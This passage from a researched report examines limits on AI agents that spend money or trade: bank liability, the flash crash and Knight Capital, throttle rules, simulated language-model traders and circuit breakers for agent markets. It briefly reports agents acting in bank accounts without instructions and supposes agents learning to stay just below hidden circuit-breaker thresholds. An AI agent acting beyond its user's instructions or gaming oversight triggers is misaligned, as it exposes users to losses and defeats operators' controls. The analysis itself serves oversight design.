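US law may currently leave customers to bear the loss when an agent overspends. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 limits what consumers lose to unauthorised transactions. But the Consumer Bankers Association explains that this protection may not apply when a consumer gives a card or login to another person who then makes payments the consumer didn't intend. On that reading, an agent that overspends would be treated like a relative who borrows the card for groceries and buys something else. Courts may have to decide whether software counts as "another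 person", and lawyers quoted in Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* expect litigation.

The law firm Dickinson Bradshaw (2026) warns that banks may have unwittingly insured their customers against agents' mistakes, because the same law can make banks liable for unauthorised transactions and other errors.

Under Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), from 24 November the bank may treat requests that come through a customer's outside AI tool as if the customer had made them. Two weeks later, PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported that regulators were examining banks' liability policies for agents. In contrast to Wells Fargo, American Express combines spending limits with purchase protection that covers transactions made by agents, according to Tearsheet's *How American Express is fixing the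 weak link in agentic commerce*.

The rules on who bears losses from an agent's spending affect how tight the caps will be. If customers bear them, a cap of $200 a month is also the most a customer can lose in a month, so careful customers will keep it low. If AI providers or card companies bear them, customers have less reason to keep the cap low, and the company that pays will want to set the cap itself.

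A better record of the buyer's instruction would settle some disputes. Mastercard is working with the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets standards for logins, on a digital credential that confirms the amount, the merchant and details of the product. A network could use it to refuse a payment for the wrong boxes, even when the supplier is correct. The network would still have trouble enforcing the request of Visa's shoe buyer, who asked to see only shoes with positive ratings, because no bank can check from a payment request whether the reviews were good.

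### Banks that keep outside agents out

Some banks have set the limit at zero. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that Citi bars outside agents from logging into customers' accounts or making transactions there, though customers can still give certain providers read-only access to their data. Bank of America is restricting agents until it works out who is liable for the payments they authorise, and it wants a person to approve money leaving an account. Wells Fargo reserves the right to block outside tools.

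JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, called letting in any outside agent "just too risky", according to Dunya News' *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (2026). The bank will keep outside agents out until it finishes building its own tools to protect customers.

Amazon bars outside shopping agents in the same way, including Meta's assistant Muse, which Walmart's profiles would admit.

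There is little evidence of actual harm so far. Dunya News cites an Axios report that some agents tried to act in bank accounts without instructions from their users. But Morgan Stanley, which also blocks outside agents, had seen no rogue ones, according to a person familiar with the matter. Rick Wurster, chief executive of the broker Charles Schwab, gets a daily report on blocked agents and said there were "not many". *AI Agents Payment Authority Pushed by Walmart and Banks* (Cross, 2026) puts the number blocked at Schwab in double digits each week. These figures count attempts, not money lost. Visa and Artemis counted stablecoin payments but did not estimate how many were mistaken or fraudulent. The case for caps on agents' payments therefore rests on arithmetic and on long experience with human cardholders, with little evidence from agents themselves.

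Banks also have a commercial reason to block agents, which could move customers' idle money to accounts that pay more. Albu cites a report by the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo that found JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest. Paying 3% on those deposits would cost the three banks $47 billion a year, close to half of their combined earnings.

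A block on logins doesn't stop an agent from paying with the customer's card. Some customers have also given agents their passwords. Banks usually flag and block the resulting payments, but if one gets through, the customer can't claim it was unauthorised.

A bank could instead admit registered agents under a velocity cap, such as $200 a day for payments to others. Customers could then use agents to pay small bills, while losses from a runaway agent would stay low. But if the bank applied the same cap to transfers between a customer's own accounts, an agent would need 50 days to move $10,000 into a better savings account, and the bank would get most of the benefit of that limit.

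## Throttles and halts in automated trading and agent markets

Banks and card companies decide for themselves how tightly to limit agents' payments, but American and European law requires firms that trade securities by computer to limit their trading systems. Two accidents show why those limits have to take effect without waiting for a person.

### The flash crash of 2010

At about 2:40 in the afternoon of 6 May 2010, a futures contract called the E-Mini and a fund called SPY, both of which track the S&P 500 share index, fell 5% in five minutes. They recovered over the next ten minutes. According to a speech about the crash from the US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), hundreds of individual shares and funds fell to a penny or less during that recovery before they rebounded too. Reid and colleagues estimate that US shares temporarily lost roughly $1 trillion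 in value.

Shortly before the fall, one large investor began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts. According to the final report by staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the investor had set its software to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. This rule stopped limiting the pace of selling when other computers began passing the same contracts back and forth. Such software sells 900 contracts in the minute after 10,000 change hands, but 4,500 if rapid reselling lifts the volume to 50,000, even though nobody new wants to buy. A deployer would make the same mistake by allowing its agents a fixed share of all activity on a platform where agents generate most of the activity.

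*The Flash Crash*, a study of detailed E-Mini trading records, found that high-frequency traders didn't cause the crash, though they got much of the blame. These traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, traded that day as they had on the three days before, buying and selling a great deal but holding little. For a short time, far more investors wanted to sell than to buy, and traders bought the excess only at a very large discount. A market can therefore crash while most of the machines in it behave normally, so a limit based on each firm's normal behaviour might never take effect.

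At 2:45:28, the futures exchange's software, not a person, paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds, and prices soon steadied and began to recover. The pause was too short for anyone to review a decision, but it gave buyers, many of them also computers, time to return. People needed months to explain the fall. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* dates the preliminary findings to 18 May and the final ones to 30 September, and the SEC speech concedes that the preliminary findings contained no real explanations.

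### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a broker that accounted for about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), describes how Knight lost more than $460 million through 45 minutes of faulty trading on 1 August 2012.

Knight's router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. An old feature of the router counted the shares it had already traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. Knight stopped using the feature in 2003. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the program without checking that the old feature still worked. In July 2012, a technician installing new software missed one of the router's eight servers. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on the old feature. When customers' orders arrived on 1 August, the eighth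 server started the old feature, which now had no counter to stop it.

Knight's router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, nearly 19,000 per order and about 1,500 a second. Knight was left with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. In 37 stocks, Knight made more than half of all trades and prices moved by more than 10%, so other investors also traded at the wrong prices.

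Knight's staff had several chances to catch the fault. From 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, Knight's systems sent them 97 e-mails that named the old feature. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When trading began, senior staff saw a large position building in one account, but their monitoring screen didn't show the account's limit, gave no automatic alerts and lagged when trading was heavy. Knight also had no written guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, and the router kept trading while its engineers searched for the cause. At one point they removed the new software from the seven healthy servers, which made those servers start the old feature as well.

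Knight lost about $10 million for each minute it took to stop the router. The account where the shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected it to the software that sent the orders. The unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so at that pace a connected limit would have stopped the router within the first second. If the loss had grown in proportion to the positions, Knight would have lost about $140,000. The account also held positions from other sources, so $2 million might have been too tight for an ordinary day. But a $200 million limit would still have stopped the router in under a minute and a half, with a loss of about $14 million.

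### What the US rule requires

The SEC had adopted a rule against this kind of accident in November 2010. Rule 15c3-5, the *Market Access Rule*, applies to brokers with direct access to an exchange, whether they trade for themselves or for customers. A broker needs controls that automatically block two kinds of order:

- orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a credit or capital limit that the broker has set in advance;
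- orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size, judged singly or over a short period, or because they duplicate earlier orders.

The first control resembles a velocity cap. The second can work as a rate limit because it covers orders whose total is too large over a short period. The rule has no numerical limits, so each broker chooses limits that suit its business. Each broker also reviews its controls at least once a year and has its chief executive certify that they comply with the rule.

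The rule also governs where the controls sit. Knight checked orders before they reached the router, when there were only 212 ordinary orders to check. The SEC faulted the firm for having no adequate control at the last point before orders left for the market, where there were millions. Similarly, if the online shop's refund agent had a limiter that counted the model's requests, it would miss a harness that sends each payment 27 times. A limiter directly in front of the payment company would catch the repeated payments.

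By the time of the accident, Knight had been violating the rule for a year. Its compliance department had reviewed the firm's controls in 2011 and concluded that they satisfied the rule, but it had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without asking what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011, after an automated system used test data to quote prices and lost nearly $7.5 million, Knight changed that system but did not investigate further. Knight later agreed to pay $12 million in the first case under the rule (SEC, 2013). The penalty was under 3% of what the accident had already cost the firm, so fear of the fine was probably never the main reason to comply.

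An AI agent that trades shares normally does so through a broker. The broker has to apply its limits to the agent's orders, regardless of the agent's model or instructions.

### The EU's execution throttle

The EU's rules for firms that trade by algorithm are more specific. Delegated Regulation 2017/589, often known as RTS 6, has applied since January 2018 and requires a firm to limit the price, value and volume of each order and the number of messages it sends. The firm must also have a *kill functionality*, a way to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at once. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) describes both the American and European rules as mandatory for conventional trading algorithms.

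Article 15 of the regulation adds a *repeated automated execution throttle*, which counts how many times a trading strategy has run. After a number of runs that the firm sets beforehand, the system switches off automatically until a designated staff member switches it back on.

The throttle resets only when a person acts, like the time-outs that Shavit and colleagues proposed for agents. Unlike those time-outs, it counts executions, and the law requires it. At the pace of Knight's router, a throttle set at 500 executions would have tripped in a third of a second.

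The shop could use the same mechanism by letting its agents send 20 refunds and then stop until an employee restarts them. If each refund is $100 and a fault begins at six in the evening, the shop loses at most $2,000 before morning, compared with $30,000 under a limit of 20 refunds an hour. However, after the twentieth refund, honest customers also have to wait until morning.

The number is hard to choose. If the agents send 960 refunds a day, a throttle of 20 requires 48 restarts, and employees might soon restart the agents without checking why they stopped. A throttle of 240 requires only four, but lets through up to $24,000 of bad refunds between restarts. The regulation leaves the number to the firm and can't ensure that the designated person looks for the cause before restarting the system, so a deployer should show that person what the agents have done since the last restart.

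### Order-to-trade ratios

Trading programs can also burden an exchange with orders that they cancel almost at once. The *order-to-trade ratio* measures this as the number of orders a firm sends for each trade it makes. EU law requires exchanges to have systems that can limit the ratio.

In 2012 the Oslo stock exchange started charging a fee for orders above 70 per trade, measured over a month. It didn't count orders that stayed unchanged for more than a second, since those give other traders a real chance to accept them. In *Throttling Hyperactive Robots* (2018), Jørgensen, Skjeltorp and Ødegaard found that traders responded by placing fewer orders per trade, while the cost of trading, the volume on offer and the volatility of prices hardly changed. Similar measures in some other markets had made trading harder, and the economists attribute the difference to Oslo's design, which targeted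 wasteful orders and spared useful ones.

A limit on the ratio of orders to trades would not have helped Knight. Its router sent millions of orders, but they led to 4 million trades, so its ratio was probably low. Such a limit mainly protects the exchange and other traders from useless messages. In a market of shopping agents, it could discourage an agent from asking a thousand sellers for a quote to buy one pair of shoes, which would leave sellers' staff with fewer requests to sort through. It would not stop the agent from buying the wrong pair a thousand times, because nearly every request would lead to a purchase and the ratio would be about one.

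### Halts for a whole market

US exchanges stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. The flash crash did not trigger an older version of the rule, which used a different index and had a first threshold of 10%, because that index fell only about 9%. The current version halted trading on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread.

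After the flash crash, exchanges also introduced a pause for single stocks, *Limit Up-Limit Down*. For large stocks, the price may not move more than 5% above or below its average over the previous five minutes. If it stays at the edge of that band for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes. Price movements trigger both halts, and exchanges can see these immediately, without having to identify the trader responsible.

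### A simulated market of language-model traders

Wang and Saxena tested whether these protections would still work if many investors handed their trading to language models. According to the paper, the broker Robinhood had already reported more than 150,000 accounts traded by agents by September 2026.

In the first experiment, three models, one each from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google, received a price history and a holding of 300 shares, and could buy, sell or hold. In half of the cases, they also saw an unsourced report that the company was under investigation for its accounts. The DeepSeek and Google models sold every time they saw the report, and the OpenAI model sold in 77% of cases. When the models sold, they nearly always sold the whole holding. The OpenAI model ignored price changes, while the DeepSeek model often sold after a large fall if it was already losing money.

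All three models also sold everything in response to a real hoax, the fake press release that cost the technology company Emulex $2.2 billion in market value within 16 minutes in 2000. The Google model sold in only 28% of cases after seeing the 2013 tweet, from a hacked news agency account, that Barack Obama had been injured in an explosion, but it sold in 96% when the researchers replaced his name with "the President". It had apparently recognised the old hoax rather than judged the claim, so its caution would not protect it against a new hoax.

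In the simulated market, one stock worth $100 trades for one hour. Traders who know its value buy when the price drops below $100 and sell when it rises above. Each agent holds 300 shares and decides once every four minutes, the minimum time a popular open-source trading agent takes. Wang and Saxena define a flash crash as a price fall of 5% or more. When the fake report appeared, the market crashed in 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents, 30% with 150, 92% with 200, and every run with 300 or more.

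These agents are very slow by the standards of automated trading. They cause a crash because they all read the same report, reach the same decision and sell everything within the same four minutes. A speed cap that made each agent take at least a minute would not prevent the crash, since they already take four, nor would a rate limit of one order an hour, since each agent needs only one order to sell everything.

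### When the news check misses some agents

One remedy is a news check, which lets an agent act on a report only if a second source confirms it. If every agent follows the rule, the fake report has no effect. But the check can fail for some agents, for example when a second outlet copies the first. When it failed for a random quarter of 800 agents, the market still crashed in 80% to 100% of runs, depending on the model. The market crashed in 88% of runs when the check failed for half of 400 agents.

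Both cases leave 200 agents unprotected, and the market crashed about as often with 200 agents and no check. The number of agents that still act on the report seems to matter much more than the share that the check stops. A check that works for 75% of agents may be adequate when there are 200 of them and useless when there are 800, so it has to stop a larger share as the population grows.

### Hard limits, freezes and exchange pauses

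Wang and Saxena also tried two software controls that work without the language model. *Hard limits* cap each agent's holding at 300 shares and stop the agent from trading once it has lost 3% of the value of a full holding. A *freeze*, which the paper calls the fast path, blocks new orders from the agents for ten minutes if the price falls by more than three times its normal variation within a minute.

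They tested the controls against the fake report and two other shocks. In one, an ordinary investor sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes. In the other, a larger sale causes a crash as large as the one in 2010 before the agents act. The table gives the average deepest price fall with 400 DeepSeek agents.

| Control | Fake report | Ordinary large sale | Crash that starts elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
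| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| News check | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Hard limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Exchange pause (Limit Up-Limit Down) | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |

Hard limits kept the agents from deepening the outside crash, because an agent that had lost 3% could no longer sell as prices fell. The limits worked less well against the fake report, since agents sold before they had lost anything, and 6% of runs still crashed. With the freeze and the hard limits together, no run crashed, even when the news check missed half of the agents.

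The effect of a limit depends on what happens when an agent reaches it. Investors often use a *stop-loss*, an order that sells automatically once the price has fallen by a set amount. When the researchers replaced the halt at a 3% loss with a stop-loss at 3%, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs. The first sales pushed other agents over their limits, and those agents' sales pushed still more over theirs. A limiter in any market of agents should therefore stop the agent and leave its position alone until someone has looked at it, because an automatic reversal could start another wave of sales.

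The exchange pause never began in the 300 runs with the fake report. The price fell by more than 5%, but the pause depends on how far the price is from its average over the last five minutes, and that average was falling too. For example, if the price drops evenly from $100 to $92 over four minutes, the five-minute average is $96.80 and 5% below that is $91.96, so an 8% fall does not trigger the pause. Exchanges designed the pause for sudden jumps, and the agents' orders arrive slowly enough to avoid it unintentionally. In the crash that started elsewhere, the pause began about twice a run and removed roughly half of the extra fall that the agents caused.

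### What the simulation says about pace

Wang and Saxena also varied how often agents decide. In the crash that started elsewhere, 400 DeepSeek agents that decided every four minutes deepened the fall from 9.2% to 17.3%. The fall was 24.6% when they decided every two minutes and 35.9% when they decided every minute. The faster agents sold sooner, before other traders had absorbed the earlier sales. This suggests that a minimum time between decisions would reduce the damage agents do once a crash has begun, though it would not prevent the crash that follows a fake report.

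Spreading out the agents' decisions made the fake report less likely to cause a crash. When each agent made decisions at its own interval of one to ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market in 13% of runs instead of all of them, but 600 agents crashed it in 97%. Splitting each sale into four smaller orders prevented every crash with 200 agents but none with 400. Giving the agents five different investor personalities had a similar effect. Each measure raised the number of agents needed to crash the market, but larger populations still crashed it.

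The averages don't show how often the freeze triggers without a shock. In an hour with no shock, ordinary trading triggered it 0.6 times with DeepSeek agents and 2.4 times with Google's, which buy when prices dip. Each freeze lasts ten minutes, so Google's agents would spend about 40% of a calm hour frozen. Loosening the trigger to five times the normal variation reduces this to 25%, and the freeze combined with hard limits still kept the fall in every shock within 1.5 points of the fall without agents. An investor who trades once a week may tolerate this many false alarms, but a deployer would have to weigh the lost trades against a crash that might come once in several years.

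These results come from one simulated stock with about the market depth of a thinly traded company. The number of agents needed for a crash grew in proportion to market depth. Real crashes are likely to be worse in one respect, because the simulation's other traders always know the stock's true value and always step in. But real agents are less alike, because they use different models, prompts and news feeds. One check supports the simulation's use of fixed response rates. When the OpenAI model instead made each decision live for 200 agents after the fake report, the market crashed in nine of ten runs, as it had with fixed rates.

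Wang and Saxena also examined the published code of seven trading agents from academic research. None had code outside the model that enforced a loss limit or a cap on holdings. None could send real orders either, so the finding is only weak evidence about commercial products. But if someone connects such code to an account, only the broker's limits restrict the model's orders before they reach the market.

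### Circuit breakers for markets of agents

In other markets, agents may soon buy services from one another, compare energy suppliers or hire other agents for parts of a task. Few of these markets have an exchange that could stop trading. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes building such controls in from the start. Tomašev and colleagues worry that many agents of limited ability, each with different skills, could together act with a general intelligence that none has alone, and that nobody would notice. Their proposal builds on *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev and others, 2025). Agents would trade in a "sandbox economy", a market that controls what passes between it and the outside world.

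The sandbox would have tiered circuit breakers. If a few agents or one part of the market became unusually active, the system would first raise their transaction fees or rate-limit them. If the problem spread, it would pause all non-essential activity. Activity would fully resume only after staff or monitoring software had classified the anomaly and, if necessary, contained it.

A false alarm does less harm when it only slows a few agents, so the first threshold can be sensitive, while a full pause needs much stronger evidence. Tiered responses work less well against a sudden event. In the simulation, the price stayed at $100 until four minutes after the fake report, and then all the agents sold within the next four minutes. A system that tried a mild measure first and waited to see whether it worked could have used up most of that time.

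Tomašev and colleagues also suggest a tiny tax on each interaction between agents, modelled on proposed taxes on financial transactions. Sending a thousand requests costs an agent almost nothing today, and a tax of a tenth of a cent on each would add a dollar. As with the Oslo fee, whether the tax discouraged spam or useful activity would depend on its design. It would have had little effect on the simulated crash, where each agent sent a single large order.

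### Mandatory delays between decision and action

Reid and colleagues recommend that shared marketplaces impose a delay between an agent's decision and the action that follows from it. Their example is a market for something like insurance or energy, where a few suppliers offer much the same service. One supplier cuts its price slightly, and thousands of customers' agents switch to it at once. The supplier can't cope with the demand and raises its price, so the agents all move on to the next cheapest, which raises its price in turn. A delay would give suppliers, regulators and other agents more time to respond, and Reid and colleagues expect it to damp the cycle. (The speed bumps on stock exchanges are far shorter, and their purpose is to help slower traders compete.)

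Delaying all agents equally may not stop them from acting at the same time. If 10,000 agents decide to switch on Monday and the market holds every switch for a day, all 10,000 switches arrive on Tuesday. Delays can even make a cycle worse if agents keep reacting to outdated prices. In simulation, traders that took four minutes to decide still caused a crash.

A delay can help in three ways. The marketplace can show suppliers the pending switches, so that a supplier about to receive 10,000 customers can say how many it will accept. It can let each agent cancel if the price changes before the switch takes effect. It can also randomise the delays so that the switches spread over a week. The simulation evidence favours random delays, since irregular timing alone cut the share of 400-agent runs that crashed from 100% to 13%.

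Reid and colleagues propose a related measure, the *clearance period*, during which a person can still cancel a transaction that two agents have agreed to. This protects an individual customer from an unwanted purchase only if a person checks, whereas a delay meant to steady a market can work without human review. A marketplace could use one waiting period for both purposes, but the useful length may differ. A household might need two days to notice an unwanted contract, while a supplier might need an hour to close its order book.

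### What a trigger would have to measure

A stock exchange has one price for each share and updates it continuously. Most agent markets have nothing so convenient, because two agents may agree a price privately and the next deal may be for a different service. The operator of a marketplace would have to use other signals:

| Signal | What it might reveal | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Transactions per minute between agents | A loop or a flood of requests | Rises on any busy day |
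| Share of customers who switch supplier in an hour | A herd | A good offer also attracts many customers |
| Share of computing power that one group of agents uses | One group taking over a shared resource | A large, legitimate customer looks the same |
| Rate at which agents create new tools | A sudden growth in what the agents can do together | The count says nothing about what the tools do |

Tomašev and colleagues name all of these except the second, which follows from Reid and colleagues' suggestion to measure how customers switch across marketplaces.

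Synchronised behaviour is the easiest to quantify. Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 1% chance of switching supplier in any given hour. If they decide independently, about ten will switch, and the number will rarely exceed 20. If 50 switch in one hour, something has made them act together. The count doesn't show whether the cause was a false rumour, a fault in a shared model or a genuine price cut. The operator also has to know that 1% is the normal rate, and a new market has no past data to establish this.

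Agents may learn to stay just below a known threshold, for instance by slowing their transactions enough to avoid triggering the breaker. Tomašev and colleagues, like Reid and colleagues, would therefore hide the trigger conditions from participants. Stock market pauses instead use public thresholds, so that traders know why trading has stopped and when it will resume. If the thresholds are secret, honest deployers can't design their agents to stay within them, and outsiders can't easily check whether the operator applies them fairly. Publishing the kinds of behaviour that can trigger a halt, while keeping the exact numbers secret and changing them periodically, might preserve some of the advantages of both approaches. An independent auditor could hold the numbers.

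Neither proposal reports a trial. Tomašev and colleagues write that many of their measures still need development, and Reid and colleagues acknowledge that choosing thresholds is difficult. The stock market offers only partial evidence, because nobody can test what would have happened on 6 May 2010 without the five-second pause, and its traders are mostly firms with capital at stake, legal obligations and staff on duty.

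The largest gap in the evidence is how alike real agents are. Wang and Saxena cite an experiment in which the forecasts of ten language models in a prediction market carried about as much information as those of 1.4 independent forecasters, and another in which more capable models traded more alike. Outside experiments, brokers already hold records from customers' agents. A broker could count how many of its agent accounts sold the same share within four minutes of the same headline, and compare that with accounts run by people. In the simulated market, 200 such sellers were enough to cause a crash in nine runs out of ten.

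## Capped agents against faster competitors

A circuit breaker or mandatory delay applies to everyone in a market, but a firm that limits only its own agents may lose business to a rival that doesn't.

### The capping game

Suppose two packaging suppliers compete for online orders worth $100,000 of profit a month. Each has a sales agent that answers buyers' requests for quotes, and each can cap its agent by having a person check every quote before it goes out. If the suppliers are equally fast, they split the orders. Otherwise, the faster one wins them all. An uncapped agent makes mistakes, such as quoting below cost, that cost its supplier $30,000 a month. With a cap, the checks and the remaining mistakes cost $5,000 a month.

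| | Supplier B caps | Supplier B doesn't cap |
|---|---|---|
| **Supplier A caps** | A and B each earn $45,000 | A loses $5,000, B earns $70,000 |
| **Supplier A doesn't cap** | A earns $70,000, B loses $5,000 | A and B each earn $20,000 |

If B caps, A earns $70,000 without a cap and $45,000 with one. If B doesn't cap, A still does better without a cap, earning $20,000 instead of losing $5,000. B faces the same choice, so neither caps, and each earns $25,000 less than if both had. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

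Let *W* be the contested profit, *s* the share of it that the faster supplier wins, and *E* the extra cost of running without a cap, which is $25,000 here. Removing the cap pays if

(*s* − ½) × *W* > *E*.

A firm gains by removing its cap whatever its rival does. If the rival is capped, the firm goes from an even split to a win, and if the rival is uncapped, the firm goes from a loss to an even split. In the example, the gain is $50,000.

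Three changes could reverse the result. The first is a rule that applies to both suppliers. A fine for running agents without a cap works if it costs a supplier more than $25,000 a month on average, so a regulator that catches one violation in five would have to set the fine above $125,000.

Liability for errors raises *E*. Suppose an uncapped agent's mistakes cost customers another $60,000 a month, and a capped agent's cost them another $10,000. If suppliers had to cover those losses too, *E* would rise to $75,000, and each supplier would do better with a cap whatever the other did.

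Customers who prefer careful agents lower *s*. If the capped supplier still wins 30% of the contested business, removing the cap gains it $20,000 and costs it $25,000. Keeping the cap is more profitable as long as the capped supplier wins more than a quarter of the contested business.

A promise to cap agents isn't enough. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) analyses a similar dilemma, in which each firm's best choice is to automate jobs, even if every firm acknowledges that all would earn more if none did. Suppliers that compete month after month have more reason to keep a promise. A supplier that drops its cap gains $25,000 in the first month, but if the other follows, it then earns $25,000 less every month than if both had kept their caps. The threat of this loss works best between two suppliers who can tell when the other has dropped its cap. Among fifty, it may be hard to tell who took the orders,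 and a newcomer has no existing cooperation to lose.

### Races and volume contests

The capped supplier in this game loses because its quotes arrive late. In other contests, the winner is whoever does more. For example, if suppliers also use agents to email potential customers, the supplier whose agents send the most emails may find the most buyers.

In this example, buyers request 30 quotes an hour, the first quote wins, and the rival supplier is as fast as an uncapped agent. The email agent could send 600 emails an hour over an eight-hour day. Each limit below applies to only one supplier.

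| Limit | Orders won out of 30 an hour | Emails sent in a day |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 4,800 |
| Ten-minute hold before each action | 0 | 4,700 |
| 100 actions an hour | 15 | 800 |
| 20 actions an hour | 10 | 160 |

A speed cap therefore does severe harm in a race and almost none in a volume contest, while a limit of 100 actions an hour does no harm in the race but cuts the number of emails by five-sixths. Whether a rate limit is generous depends on how many requests come in, so an agent limited to 100 an hour could still lose orders if a promotion brought 300 requests in one hour. A minimum gap between actions would reduce the number of emails far more than a hold would, since a one-minute gap would let a single agent send only 480 a day.

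The cheapest limit may do little for oversight, since a cap of 100 quotes an hour doesn't give anyone time to check a quote before it goes out. A supplier could instead let the agent quote immediately and delay a later step, for example by reserving the right to withdraw a quote within an hour. Buyers might then prefer a rival's firm offer.

### Microsoft's simulated marketplace

How much a hold disadvantages a seller depends on how buyers' agents choose among offers. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) tested this at Microsoft with a simulated market in which an assistant agent represents each customer and a service agent represents each business. The assistant searches for businesses, messages them, receives order proposals and pays for the one it chooses.

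The researchers invented Mexican restaurants and contractors, along with their customers. The smaller market had 33 customers and 99 businesses, and the larger had 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer wanted one to three items from a business with one or two particular features, such as outdoor seating. A purchase that met the whole request was worth twice the average price of the items, and any other purchase was worth nothing. The models included OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and smaller open-weight models, which anyone can download.

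Every model favoured the first proposal it received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time across markets and rarely choosing the third. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of responding first at 10- to 30-fold. GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5 chose the first proposal every time in some conditions. The bias was weakest when GPT-4.1 hired contractors. It chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%, a 4.5-fold advantage that is well below that range.

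The order of search results mattered much less. When three identical businesses differed only in their place on the list, GPT-4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each about equally often. The assistants apparently accepted the first adequate offer they received without comparing it with later ones. Bansal and colleagues warn that businesses would then gain more from responding faster than from improving what they sell.

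Taking the first offer doesn't hurt the customer if the proposals are equally good. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result when the software showed them only the three best-matching businesses. But as the number of search results rose from three to 100, customers' total gains fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning) and 65.4% with Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that assistants contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted an early proposal from one of them.

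With such buyers, a supplier that holds its quotes for ten minutes would lose nearly all contested orders, as in the capping game, and it might lose later orders too. *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets* (2026) models buyers who learn from earlier buyers' experience. In that model, the market can effectively lose sellers if pessimistic beliefs keep buyers from trying them. A slow seller that rarely wins an order would have little chance to correct such beliefs.

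### Do newer models still take the first offer?

Later tests suggest that capable models are now good at comparing options side by side. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) had 28 models make 3,600 choices among New York hotel rooms and repeated each choice with the order swapped. Five small open-weight models took the first listing 88% to 100% of the time. The other 23, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, responded to the rooms themselves, and most of them were sensitive to price. But the rooms all appeared at once, so the test can't show whether an agent would wait for a second offer.

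*A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) measured the monetary value of first place on a list by raising the first product's price until the model chose it only half the time. For price-sensitive models, first place was worth at most 3.2%, or about $4 on a $130 pair of headphones. It was worth 14% for GPT-4o mini and over 80% for two models that hardly react to price. If arriving first worked like being listed first, a capped seller could make up for its delay with a small discount when dealing with a price-sensitive model. That looks optimistic, because GPT-4o, one of the price-sensitive models, took the first proposal every time in some of Microsoft's conditions.

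List order still matters a lot in some settings. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) reports an exploratory result in which agents chose between tools with identical descriptions. The first-listed tool's share was about 72 percentage points higher, though Claude favoured the second.

In the test closest to waiting for offers, the agent decides when to stop searching. *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in simulated online shops that could promote some products over others, as real shops do. In the hardest tasks, the agent had to find the best of 2,112 products spread over 88 pages. GPT-5.6-Sol, set to reason at length, bought the best product in 90% of runs when the shop was neutral. When the shop promoted other products, the model failed in all 50 runs. Each time, it stopped on the first page and bought something that met the customer's basic requirements.

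Newer models did better in smaller shops with about 70 products per task. In a shop that promoted other products over the best one, GPT-5 never bought the best product at low reasoning effort, while GPT-5.6-Sol bought it in 51.7% of runs at low effort and 90% at high effort. Still, results from the large shop suggest that even a strong model can settle for an early, acceptable option when finding a better one takes more searching. The preference for first proposals is probably the same kind of failure, so it may well persist in newer models, but these tests don't measure it directly.

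Arriving first can also affect the price. In the trading experiments in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), the first offer influenced the opening offers of agents on the other side of the market, although nothing required them to stay near it. The large Gemini agents took profitable trades more readily than the large GPT agents, which held out for more. How much a seller loses from a delay may therefore depend on the buyer's model.

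### A buyer that waits

A buyer's agent can remove the advantage of replying first by asking several sellers for quotes, setting a deadline and comparing all the quotes that arrive by then. If the deadline is one hour, a supplier can hold its quotes for ten minutes of review without losing orders because of the delay, but one that takes two hours will lose every order. The buyer's deadline therefore limits how much time sellers have for review.

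If waiting buyers split their orders evenly between the two suppliers and the rest take the first quote, removing the cap is no longer profitable once half the buyers wait. Buyers also benefit from waiting. If quotes are spread evenly between $80 and $120, the first one averages $100, the lowest of three averages $90 and the lowest of nine averages $84. Each buyer gets this saving whatever the others do, so buyers don't face the dilemma that suppliers face over capping. Waiting fails when the product is scarce, since the last hotel room may be gone in an hour.

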